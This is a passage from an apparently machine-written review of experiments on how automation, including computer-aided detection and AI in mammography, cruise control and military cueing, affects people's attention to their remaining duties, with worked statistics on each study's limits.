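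Practice had a different effect in *The Effects of Automation Reliability and Experience on Attention* (Fisk, Cullen and Rogers, 2012). Sixty participants worked on several computer tasks with software that signalled when and where to look. Both highly reliable and less reliable software helped them, but only the highly reliable kind helped more as they gained experience. *The Effects of Experience and Strategy on Visual Attention Allocation* (Cullen, Fisk and colleagues, 2014) reported the same pattern. The results may differ from those of 1992 because people were learning to use the alerts as well as learning the tasks. These gains are weak evidence about remaining duties, because the alerts directed people to the same work that the experiments scored.

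An experiment with pilots shows that automating one task can affect two remaining duties differently. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, monitored a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. Software helped only with the targets. In one condition it did the whole targeting task, and in another it found and identified the target but left the pilot to fire.

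The pilots held the flight path more accurately with either kind of automation than without it, and most accurately when the software did everything. They caught nearly every fault on the lights and gauges in all conditions, and did not respond significantly faster or slower with automation than in fully manual flight. But they took longer to respond under full automation (3.81 seconds) than when they kept control of the trigger (3.28 seconds).

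Hancock takes the half-second delay as some support for keeping the pilot involved, but it could also come from the experiment's rules. In the fully automated condition, pilots knew they would have to report afterwards how many targets the software had correctly destroyed, so they had to keep a mental count while watching the gauges. If so, supervising the software would have caused the delay. With only 12 pilots, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference between automated and manual flight in either direction.

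### A duty that people have to remember

Many safety duties are things a person must remember to do at intervals, unlike tracking a target or watching a dial, which are continuous. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the system stable while the repair ran. Each student also had two side duties, remembering to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and clicking an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

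The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. All the students worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, one group continued by hand, and the other three groups had software that helped with the faults. The first of these groups had software that only diagnosed the fault. The second group's software also listed what to do. The third group's software diagnosed the fault and, once the student agreed, carried out all the steps itself.

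Of the tasks in these experiments, recording the carbon dioxide level is the most similar to a nurse's breath count. Students with the most automated software got better at it as soon as they began using the software. Those with the other two kinds improved more slowly, and those without software hardly changed. Response times to the icon did not change significantly in any group. Seeing the icon appear reminds people to respond, which may be why they did not need spare capacity to keep doing so.

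This is good evidence of relief, but Manzey and colleagues scored the side duties only while a student was dealing with a fault. Those were the busiest moments, when automation could relieve the student most. The scores don't cover the quiet stretches, in which Young and Stanton's theory predicts decay. An entry also counted if it came within five seconds of the full minute, which shows that the student remembered to make it but not whether the student took in the number. Bainbridge warned of this problem with operators' logs.

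Near the end of the fourth block, the software gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had software accepted it. In the group without software, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the software was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. So automation improved performance on a task the students still did by hand and produced automation bias in the same groups, and measuring only one of these effects would have led to a partly wrong conclusion.

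### When freed attention went nowhere useful

Automation helped much less in an experiment in which 60 university students drove a simulated army vehicle by remote control. They had to steer along a route, watch a video feed for armed people, and report changes on a map. For 29 of them, software could take over the steering. These students correctly identified 47.8% of the map changes with the software's help and 44.4% when they steered themselves. They spotted no more armed people with the software than without it.

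The other 31 students could have a sound that played whenever the map changed. The sound raised the share of changes they identified from 43.6% to 64.0%. According to multiple resource theory, it should also have freed their eyes for the video, because they no longer had to keep checking the map. But they did not spot significantly more armed people with the sound than without it. They reported working harder than the students with automatic steering, so the sound may have drawn effort to the map instead of freeing it.

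Across both groups, students spotted 71.3% of the armed people in sessions where the automation stayed on, and 75.3% in sessions where it was on only half the time. This is only a weak hint of displacement, because no session ran entirely without automation, and a direct comparison of periods with more and less automation showed no significant difference in how many armed people students spotted.

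### Eighteen experiments together

With results this mixed and groups this small, it helps to look at many experiments at once. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation did so by ranking. For each experiment it put the conditions in order from least to most automated, put people's results in order too, and measured how well the orders agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. When only the results contain ties, the formula is

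τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs without a tie)

A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one. The carbon dioxide experiment had four conditions, which form six pairs. The two intermediate kinds of software tied, and the other five pairs were in the expected order, so τ = 5 ÷ √(6 × 5), or 0.91.

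| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary tasks, while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Secondary tasks, after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

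The third row matters most for remaining duties. Three of its eight experiments showed a strong improvement in the secondary tasks with more automation, five showed no effect, and none showed a decline. A zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences. The method also doesn't account for effect size, so a barely detectable improvement counts as much as a large one. Still, if automation strongly and routinely drew people away from their other tasks in the laboratory, at least one of the eight experiments would probably have shown a decline.

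The results in the workload row are more mixed than the average suggests. Reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. This is a reason to doubt any plan that assumes a new machine will free attention for other duties. The second row shows that people who had more automation did worse when they had to take back the main task.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army study in which 17 military aviators could choose which of four subtasks to automate in a version of the task battery. They were most likely to automate fuel management and tracking. A 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a 1.06-point rise in the task score, but not with a fall in reported workload. The score result does not separate the automated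 subtasks from those done by hand, so it cannot show whether automating some subtasks helped the aviators with the rest.

### What carries over to real jobs

Fourteen of the 18 pooled experiments used students, but this may matter less than it seems, because the few experiments with experts showed a similar trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown. The participants' lack of practice on the particular tasks is a bigger worry. They had practised for minutes or hours, whereas nurses have years of practice, and the 1992 results suggest that relief fades with practice.

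The sessions were also short and busy. Hancock's pilots had two faults a minute on their lights and gauges, in trials of four to six minutes. Hancock acknowledges that real faults are much rarer, and that these conditions may have hidden the decline in attention that sets in over long watches. A person with two manual tasks always has something to do, so these experiments hardly test the theory that capacity shrinks when workload is very low.

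The fixed list of tasks is a more serious limitation. In the laboratory, a participant who no longer has to watch the dials can only track the target, manage the fuel or do nothing, because there is no second patient, phone or colleague with a question. The O-ring model assumes that freed time goes to the remaining tasks, and the experiments nearly guarantee that it does. Their results show what people *can* do with freed attention when they have no other work, whereas on a ward or in a control room, managers and workers decide how to use it.

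Participants also knew that every task counted. In the 1992 complacency experiment, they were told during training to give all three tasks equal attention, and each then received feedback on all three. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts neglect when an employer measures one duty and not another, so an experiment that measures every task can't test that prediction. It also can't fairly test risk compensation, because nobody in the simulated aircraft can be hurt.

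Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. In their view, simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple systems do not scale up to complex ones. This is a strong reason not to apply the numbers above to a hospital, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the results. The theory that automation *as such* pulls attention away from manual work should also hold in experiments on a desktop computer, where it mostly fails.

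Experimenters could bring the usual design closer to real work with a modest change: adding a duty that has no on-screen prompt and no feedback, such as noting every ten minutes whether a gauge looks normal. Some participants would have another task automated and others would not, and everyone would be free to read or use their phones. If the people with automation skipped the gauge more often, that would be the kind of displacement that hospitals worry about. If they skipped it less often, there would be evidence of relief beyond tasks that prompt people to act.

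## Search experiments in which software marks only some targets

Visual search resembles real safety work in a way the desktop tasks do not, because nothing on the screen reminds people to look for targets that software has left unmarked. In the usual experiment, people search a series of images while a computer marks some of the targets, and researchers count how many of the unmarked targets people find. Much of this research simulates radiologists' work with computer-aided detection (CAD), though soldiers and airport screeners face similar tasks.

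A fair comparison uses the same targets with and without the software. Comparing marked with unmarked targets in a single session would be misleading, because software tends to miss faint or unusual targets, which people also find hard. People would find fewer of the unmarked targets even if the marks did not affect their search.

Most experiments have studied targets that the software was supposed to find, such as a tumour that tumour-detection software misses. Fewer have studied targets that the software is not designed to detect, such as a broken rib, although these are a clearer case of a duty left to people.

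### When the software misses one of its own targets

In 2012 the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training as they searched for a target letter hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other letters. The rest searched without marks.

In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where the target might be. People with marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed equivalent targets. In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help people judge what a letter was rather than where to look. These marks did not improve performance, but they did not significantly worsen it on unmarked targets either. In both experiments, people with marks looked at less of the image.

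People can search less of an image without measurably missing more targets. Only the first experiment showed a loss in detection, possibly because its marks gave locations and so could replace searching, while the marks in the second helped identify letters that people still had to find. But each experiment had only about two dozen participants, so a modest loss in the second could have gone undetected.

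The targets in those experiments were far more common than cancers are in breast screening. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used an artificial task modelled on mammography and varied how often targets appeared. The loss on unmarked targets was larger when targets were rare. An interactive form of CAD caused no such loss, but *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that Drew and colleagues compared each form only with unaided search, not with the other form.

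A calculation shows why rarity could matter so much. Suppose software marks 75% of targets and puts a false mark on 10% of images that contain no target. If a share p of all images contain a target, the chance that an image without marks contains one is

0.25p ÷ (0.25p + 0.90(1 − p))

When half of all images contain a target, 22% of unmarked images contain one, but when only one image in 100 does, the figure falls to about one in 360. A person who has learned these odds from experience has little reason to expect a target in an unmarked image, and Wickens's model of where people look predicts a shorter search. Searching less is reasonable unless missing a target is far worse than spending a few extra seconds looking, as it is with cancer.

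### Searching less before the help arrives

The United States Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read an image unaided before they turn on computer-aided detection (CAD). Reading in this order should protect their own search, but they still know that CAD will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether that knowledge makes the first search less thorough.

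Fifty-two people without medical expertise searched 100 synthetic images, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of breast cancer. In the CAD condition, the marks appeared only after participants had searched on their own. The 48 participants whose eyes were tracked looked at less of the image during this first search than they did when no marks were coming.

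Computer-aided detection (CAD) had a safety-net effect on how participants looked, but they did not find significantly fewer of the targets it left unmarked, and they found many more of the ones it marked.

Du-Crow and colleagues give a t statistic for each comparison. Dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the average change, measured in standard deviations of the change across participants. For coverage of the image this is 5.48 ÷ √48, or 0.79, which is large. For unmarked targets it is 0.88 ÷ √52, or 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends to about 0.4, so a large loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. Participants could also search again after the marks appeared, and may have looked at places they had skipped.

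### Experienced readers with current AI

Professional readers can become much worse at detecting cancers that the software misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

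The order of the readings is unlikely to explain the fall, because everybody read without AI first and any memory of the images should have helped the second time. Readers may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer, but they may also have become stricter in general about what they reported in the second round. A stricter reader misses more cancers and raises fewer false alarms. The test included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, up from 21% without it. Had they simply followed the marks, they should have made more false alarms on these cases. A second reading without AI would have shown whether the software caused the change.

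The scores beside the marks may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the published version of the study, describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when they read it without AI, but only two did with AI.

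Readers' eye movements changed much less than their detection rate. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) a second, compared with 0.47 when they read without the AI. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the loss of almost half their detections. They may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a less adverse set of images. Twelve breast radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI than without it, although they looked at less of the breast.

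| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (P = 0.06) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |

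The *area under the curve* in the first row is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

Even without AI, the radiologists' fixations covered only about a ninth of the breast, yet they found more than four-fifths of the cancers. Experts evidently do not need to look directly at most of an image, so coverage is a poor substitute for counting the cancers they find. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low AI scores helped radiologists move quickly through clearly normal cases and that high scores prompted a second look.

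An overall gain can coexist with a loss on the cancers that software misses:

net change = (share marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share unmarked × loss on unmarked cancers)

Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a test set in which the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. With a 32-point loss in the percentage of those cancers that readers detected, the gain on the others would have to exceed 17 points for readers to find more cancers overall. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 4 points would outweigh the same loss. Gommers and colleagues' averages are therefore encouraging for patients as a group, but harm is still possible for the few whose cancer the AI misses. Gommers acknowledges that radiologists could miss cancers by relying too much on wrong suggestions, but considers the risk relatively low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

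### Cues on the battlefield

Better software would leave fewer breast cancers unmarked, but it would not help people find targets it isn't designed to mark. Military researchers have tested that situation since the 1990s. They worried about *attentional tunnelling*, in which a person focuses on one display, cue or place for so long that they miss important events elsewhere.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, put 16 people, half of them army personnel, in a virtual-reality room that surrounded them with hilly terrain. The participants searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines through a simulated helmet display. For half of these targets, an arrow on the display pointed toward the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view. Occasionally the terrain contained a nuclear device, which the display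 never pointed to. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took precedence over everything else.

The arrow helped people find the ordinary targets, but they missed the nuclear device more often when an arrow was pointing to something else. This is a nearly pure case of displacement, because the software made no mistake, it was never meant to find the device, and participants knew that the device mattered most. Participants also still had to monitor information on the helmet display, and none of the display or task conditions significantly affected how well they did that.

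The loss was smaller when the symbols appeared at the target's position in the terrain than when they stayed in the centre of the display, possibly because symbols in the terrain draw a person's eyes across more of the scene.

Tunnelling is not the only possible explanation. When people search for a tank without help, they look at much of the landscape on the way and may come across the device by accident. A cue takes them straight to the tank. A standard model of visual search, which Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, sets out, shows how much this could matter. It assumes that people inspect objects one at a time and stop when they find the target. The average search time is

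unaided: a + t × N/2
with a perfect cue: a + t

N is the number of objects, t is the time to inspect one, and a is the time to confirm and respond. Suppose there are 40 objects and each takes a quarter of a second to inspect. The unaided searcher inspects about 20 of them, which gives a roughly even chance of coming across a second target that could be anywhere. With the cue, the searcher inspects only one object and saves almost five seconds. That is enough time to inspect about 19 more, which would bring the chance back to about even.

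So in this model the cue saves time but removes the accidental discoveries the searcher would have made in that time. The searcher has to spend all the saved time looking for the second target just to do as well as before. Some manual work outside visual search also leads to accidental discoveries. A nurse who takes a pulse by hand, for example, spends that time beside the patient and may notice laboured breathing.

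### How rare the uncued threat is

Warden ran three experiments with newer technology: a wide desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset that overlays symbols on the real world, and a moving scene in virtual reality. In each, participants searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, higher-priority target, which never was. Cues made people faster and more accurate at finding the routine target, but people also tended to follow cues that pointed to the wrong place. Warden found only a trend towards more misses of the uncued target, so these experiments support Yeh and colleagues' result weakly at best.

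The inconsistency may come partly from differences in how often people encounter the uncued target. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) studied *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Participants played a video game in which they watched over a military scene and clicked on any threat they saw. Cues pointed to the common threats but never to a rare one.

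In the first experiment, every participant met the rare threat repeatedly, with and without cues. The cues drew a good deal of attention to the common threats, but the rise in misses of the rare threat could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, each participant met the rare threat only once, and only some had cues. Those with cues missed it more often. A third experiment repeated this design in virtual reality, and useful cues again led people to miss the rare threat.

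People presumably started looking for the rare threat after encountering it a few times, much as pilots became more alert after a first surprise in the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled. The first experiment may therefore have understated the harm cues do.

Nicoll also tested cues that carried no useful information. In the second experiment these cues also increased misses, and reliance on good advice cannot explain that increase. Extra symbols clutter the view and can hide a threat or compete with it. But in virtual reality, people with useless cues did about as well as people with none, so clutter does not explain the whole effect of useful cues.

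### Other diseases on the same scan

Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, came closest to testing the broken-rib problem in medicine. They wanted to know whether computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) could reduce *satisfaction of search*, an error in which radiologists overlook a second abnormality after finding a first. If software marked lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, radiologists might have more attention for everything else.

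Berbaum and colleagues had sixteen readers examine 57 chest X-rays, about half of which showed various real abnormalities. The readers saw each X-ray twice, once as it was and once with an artificial nodule added. A simulated CAD prompt marked every artificial nodule and nothing else. The study measured how well readers detected the other, unmarked abnormalities.

Accuracy on the other abnormalities, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.68 without the added nodule and 0.65 with the nodule and its CAD prompt. Berbaum and colleagues did not show that the prompt caused this drop, because the two conditions also differed in the nodule, which can distract a reader without any software. In an earlier experiment, readers saw added nodules without prompts, and the loss of accuracy was not significantly different. Perfect prompts helped readers report more nodules but did not prevent the loss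 on the other abnormalities.

Readers with prompts also seemed to demand stronger evidence before they reported one of the other abnormalities, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers may have searched less for those abnormalities.

The area under the curve can hide such a change because it measures how well readers separate diseased from healthy images, wherever they draw the line. Suppose a reader's suspicion of healthy X-rays averages 0 and of diseased ones 0.66, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the scores follow bell curves, the area is 0.68. The reader can then choose a cut-off:

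| Reports anything with suspicion above | Diseased X-rays reported | Healthy X-rays wrongly reported | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 31% | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 16% | 0.68 |

Readers detect a third less disease, yet the accuracy score stays the same. Taib and colleagues' readers, who missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, may also have become stricter about what they reported. Studies that report only the area under the curve, or only the detection rate, cannot distinguish a stricter reader from one who sees less.

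The response sheet in Berbaum and colleagues' study included instructions to accept or reject the CAD prompt and then continue describing other abnormal features. These instructions may also have made readers less likely to miss the other abnormalities. Readers in a busy hospital may not get such a reminder.

An experiment with chest CT scans, which are three-dimensional and take longer to search, was more reassuring. Fifteen radiologists in training read 51 scans, and simulated CAD prompts greatly improved their detection of lung nodules without reducing their detection of other abnormalities. Satisfaction of search did not appear in that experiment even without prompts. It also did not lower accuracy when 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. These results suggest that finding one abnormality does not always distract a radiologist from the next,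 so a prompt that helps find the first will not necessarily do so either.

Current AI should be tested in a similar way, because it finds more disease and makes fewer false marks than the CAD systems of 2007. Recent work on incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for a scan, mostly addresses a different question. Thomas, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions*, used AI to search chest CT scans from June 2017 for breast lesions that the original radiologists had missed. The missed lesions averaged 1.4 centimetres across, while the reported ones averaged 3.0 centimetres. AI flagged the scans that needed a second look, so reviewers viewed 97.3% fewer images than a complete second reading would have required.

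Software can automate part of the remaining duty after people have done it imperfectly. To find out whether AI for lung nodules causes radiologists to overlook breast lesions, researchers would have to provide the AI on some scans and not others, and compare how many breast lesions the radiologists report.

### Guns and knives in hand luggage

Airport security screeners must find guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of bags, while explosives detection software looks only for bombs. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested whether such software harms the search for guns and knives, with 100 professional screeners from an international airport.

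Each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, always hidden inside an electronic device. One group saw the devices in separate trays without software. A second saw them in trays with software that drew a red frame around suspected explosives. A third had the software but saw the devices inside packed bags, which made the search harder. The software framed 12 of the 16 bombs and something harmless in 34 other images. It never framed anything in an image with a gun or a knife.

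The software did not affect how well screeners detected guns and knives. The first two groups provide the fairest comparison, since both saw devices in trays. Screeners in the third group detected knives slightly better, though one might expect packed bags to make everything harder to find. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the alarms do not impair attention to other weapons.

This is the best evidence from working professionals that automation can leave a remaining duty intact, but the experiment's conditions made that duty easier to perform. Guns and knives made up two-thirds of all the targets, so screeners had good reason to keep expecting them. The nuclear device and Nicoll's rare threat were much less common, and that may matter more than whether the participants were soldiers, students or security staff. Screeners in every group also found guns very easily, which left little room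 to detect an improvement.

Each image contained at most one weapon, and a gun or knife never shared a bag with a red frame. The experiment could therefore test whether screeners treat an unframed bag as safe, but not whether a frame around a harmless laptop makes them overlook a knife beside it. Yeh and colleagues found their loss when a cue and an uncued target appeared in the same scene. CASRA, a research centre for aviation security, has publicised a study in which misplaced explosives cues reduced detection, which is another reason to test a frame and a knife together.

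Screeners did much worse with bombs that the software had missed, overlooking 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the software, which would make it automation bias rather than neglect of another duty.

A miss rate of 60% does not by itself show that the software made screeners careless. With its help, they found about half of all the bombs in trays, and the group without it found significantly fewer, so unaided screeners also missed more than half. For devices in bags, no group worked without software, so nobody knows how many of those bombs unaided screeners would have missed.

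Screeners also ignored 42% of correct alarms for bombs in trays and 54% of those for bombs in bags. They would have found more bombs by sending every framed bag for a manual search. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) supports the same conclusion with two experiments on screeners at two airports. Screeners detected explosives best when an alarm automatically sent the bag for further examination, though false alarms rose slightly. Screeners with little experience gained the most from the software, while experienced screeners improved only at spotting bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonators that make a complete bomb recognisable.

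If screeners no longer had to spend part of their 15 seconds deciding whether a red frame was right, they would still have to look for guns, knives and any bombs that raised no alarm. They might search the rest of the bag more carefully, or they might treat the absence of an alarm as permission to move on, depending partly on how often they expect to find anything in it.

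## Simulator and test-track studies of drivers and train crews

The automated task is easier to separate from the remaining duties in driving than in reading X-rays. *Adaptive cruise control* works the accelerator and brakes to hold a speed the driver has chosen, slowing the car to keep a set gap behind slower traffic. The driver still has to steer and watch for pedestrians, debris and cars pulling out of side roads. Researchers can also compare the same driver on the same road with the system on and off, which few workplaces allow.

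Cruise control might relieve drivers, who no longer have to check the speedometer or judge the gap to the car ahead. It might also lead to behavioural adaptation. The OECD's 1990 definition, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios quote in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (2026), is broad enough to include unplanned improvements, though most researchers have looked for harm.

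### Cruise control with a side task

Some of the clearest evidence of displacement comes from a test track. In 2004, Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 experienced drivers follow another car under three conditions, in an order that varied from driver to driver. The researchers describe the gap to the car in front as a *time headway*:

headway in seconds = distance to the car in front ÷ speed

| Condition | Headway | Distance at 100 km/h |
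|---|---|---|
| Driver controls the gap | 2.0 seconds on average | 56 metres |
| Cruise control, short setting | 1.4 seconds | 39 metres |
| Cruise control, long setting | 2.4 seconds | 67 metres |

The drivers also had a hazard detection task and a side task of locating as many items as they could. With cruise control they located more items per minute but responded more slowly to the hazards. They also wandered more within their lane, although they still did all the steering. A longer gap makes up for a slow response only if the danger is the car in front, and not if it is a pedestrian stepping out from the kerb.

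People who scored high on a sensation-seeking questionnaire showed larger effects in both their response to hazards and their steering. That fits risk compensation, which predicts the most change among people who gain something from taking risks. The drivers also trusted the system more after using it, and a simulated failure during one drive did not lower their trust.

Rudin-Brown and Parker gave their drivers a side task, and the drivers spent the attention that cruise control freed on that task. Drivers without one might have spent it on the road. Whether drivers had a side task may explain much of the disagreement between studies. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, reviewed road and simulator experiments and concluded that automation can improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if they are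 motivated or told to look for things around them, but that their awareness gets worse than in manual driving if they take up tasks unrelated to driving.

The review also suggests that cruise control alone frees rather little attention. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 on average when driving by hand, 38.6 with cruise control, and 22.7 when the car also steered. With cruise control, they completed 12% more tasks on an in-car display than in manual driving, and when the car also steered, they completed 161% more. These averages come from different sets of experiments, so the exact gaps mean little, but adding automatic steering clearly has a larger effect than adding cruise control alone.

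Even the small fall in workload does not appear in every experiment. In *Taking the load off* (2004), Young and Stanton compare two experiments that used the same simulator and secondary task. Cruise control reduced workload in the one where drivers followed a car at a steady 50 miles an hour for two minutes at a time, but showed no effect in the other, where they drove at 70 for ten minutes. If such modest differences determine whether cruise control frees any attention, studies will also disagree about how drivers use that attention.

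Side tasks cannot fully explain drivers' late reactions. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2011 study in which drivers with cruise control did no more side tasks than other drivers but still reacted late in critical situations. Another study they cite found no significant change in speed or following distance.

### Automatic speed or automatic steering

Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, asked whether it matters which part of driving a machine takes over. Forty-nine drivers made the same 45-minute motorway trip three times in a moving simulator in Leeds. On the first trip they drove by hand. On the second, 25 had adaptive cruise control and steered themselves, while the other 24 had automatic steering and controlled their own speed. On the third, everybody had both systems. The researchers told them the systems were completely reliable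 but that they should take the same care as on a real road.

The drivers could bring magazines, puzzles, snacks or DVDs and use them whenever they felt comfortable. Cameras tracked how much they looked at the road straight ahead. The table shows how much this fell, in standard deviations, where 0.5 is moderate and anything above 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Trip | Cruise control first | Automatic steering first |
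|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the trip with a DVD running | By hand | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| | One system | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| | Both systems | 23.1% | 43.7% |
| Fall in looking at the road ahead, compared with driving by hand | One system | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| | Both systems | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Drivers with cruise control hardly used the DVD player until the car also steered, whereas drivers with automatic steering started using it immediately. Carsten and colleagues attribute this to how much visual attention each task requires. Drivers who are steering have to watch where the road goes, and an unsteered car leaves its lane within seconds. Holding a steady speed on a quiet motorway needs only occasional corrections, so drivers who no longer steer can look away for much longer.

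If this is right, steering by hand helps drivers keep looking for hazards, because both tasks require them to look at the road. Wickens's interference score can't represent this benefit, since it assumes that two visual tasks interfere with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes the case where doing one task makes another easier. A designer who wants drivers to keep watching for pedestrians would then do better to automate speed control than steering, even though steering takes more effort.

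The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the DVD figures make it look. The difference between the groups on the second trip could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Both groups also looked less at the road ahead, by similar amounts, and if anything the fall was larger in the cruise control group. Among the 24 drivers who never switched on a DVD, the fall was somewhat larger with automatic steering (0.83 against 0.68), but these groups were very small.

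All the drivers made the three trips in the same order. Carsten and colleagues chose this order to see whether habits from partial automation carried over to full automation, but it meant that everybody had already driven the road twice by the time they used both systems together. Some of the extra DVD-watching may therefore have come from boredom. The researchers measured how much drivers' eyelids closed and found no steady rise in fatigue, which rules out sleepiness as an explanation but leaves familiarity with the road as a possible one. The order cannot explain a difference between the groups on the second trip, because both had driven the road once by then.

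Drivers could also look away from the road ahead without neglecting a duty. The area that counted as "ahead" was a small circle around the driver's usual point of gaze, so a glance at a mirror or at a car in the next lane fell outside it. No hazards appeared on any trip and other traffic never got in the driver's way, so nobody had the chance to miss anything. A driver who sees an empty motorway ahead also has some reason to relax.

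*Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions* (Jamson, Merat and Carsten, 2013), a later study from Leeds, found that drivers again paid more attention to entertainment and less to the road when the car drove itself, but looked at the road more when traffic was heavy.

### Four drives in two weeks

Most of these drivers were new to the system they were using. Those who reacted slowly to a hazard may have come to rely on the system and let their own driving get worse, in which case their reactions should get slower with experience. Or they may not yet have understood what the system does, in which case their reactions should get faster.

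The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) followed 48 drivers through four simulator sessions over about two weeks. Twelve drivers had no assistance, twelve had a lane-keeping system, twelve had cruise control that followed other cars very closely, at half a second, and twelve had both systems. The lane-keeping system vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and gently steered the car back if it crossed the line. None of the drivers had a side task.

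In the first session, all four groups looked through the windscreen about equally. From then on, drivers with cruise control looked through the windscreen more, and at the inside of the car less, than drivers without cruise control. The researchers think these drivers had stopped checking their speed and used the time to watch the road. They also tested whether the drivers' gaze had narrowed to one part of the windscreen, as attentional tunnelling would predict, and found no sign that it had.

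This is relief, at least as measured by where people looked, and it appeared only after they had got used to the system. The eye tracker did not distinguish the speedometer from the rest of the interior, so the explanation is a plausible inference. It also fits the SEEV model, in which people look less at a dial when they no longer need its information.

In both the first and last sessions, each driver encountered either a deer running across the road or a barrel rolling off a truck into the car's path.

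| Group | Crashed in session 1 | Crashed in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Lane keeping | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Cruise control | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Both | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The drivers with cruise control did not get worse with experience, which counts against the idea that they were letting their driving slip. But drivers with no assistance improved by the same amount, so practice in the simulator could account for the improvement. The events were also so hard to avoid that more than four in five drivers crashed, which makes crashes a poor measure of who was paying more attention. The extra looking through the windscreen may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all.

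Drivers who had only lane keeping were less likely to brake than the others (P = 0.03), and the researchers could not explain the difference. Drivers with both systems did brake, so lane keeping by itself is not an obvious cause. The study made many comparisons on few people, so this result could easily be due to chance.

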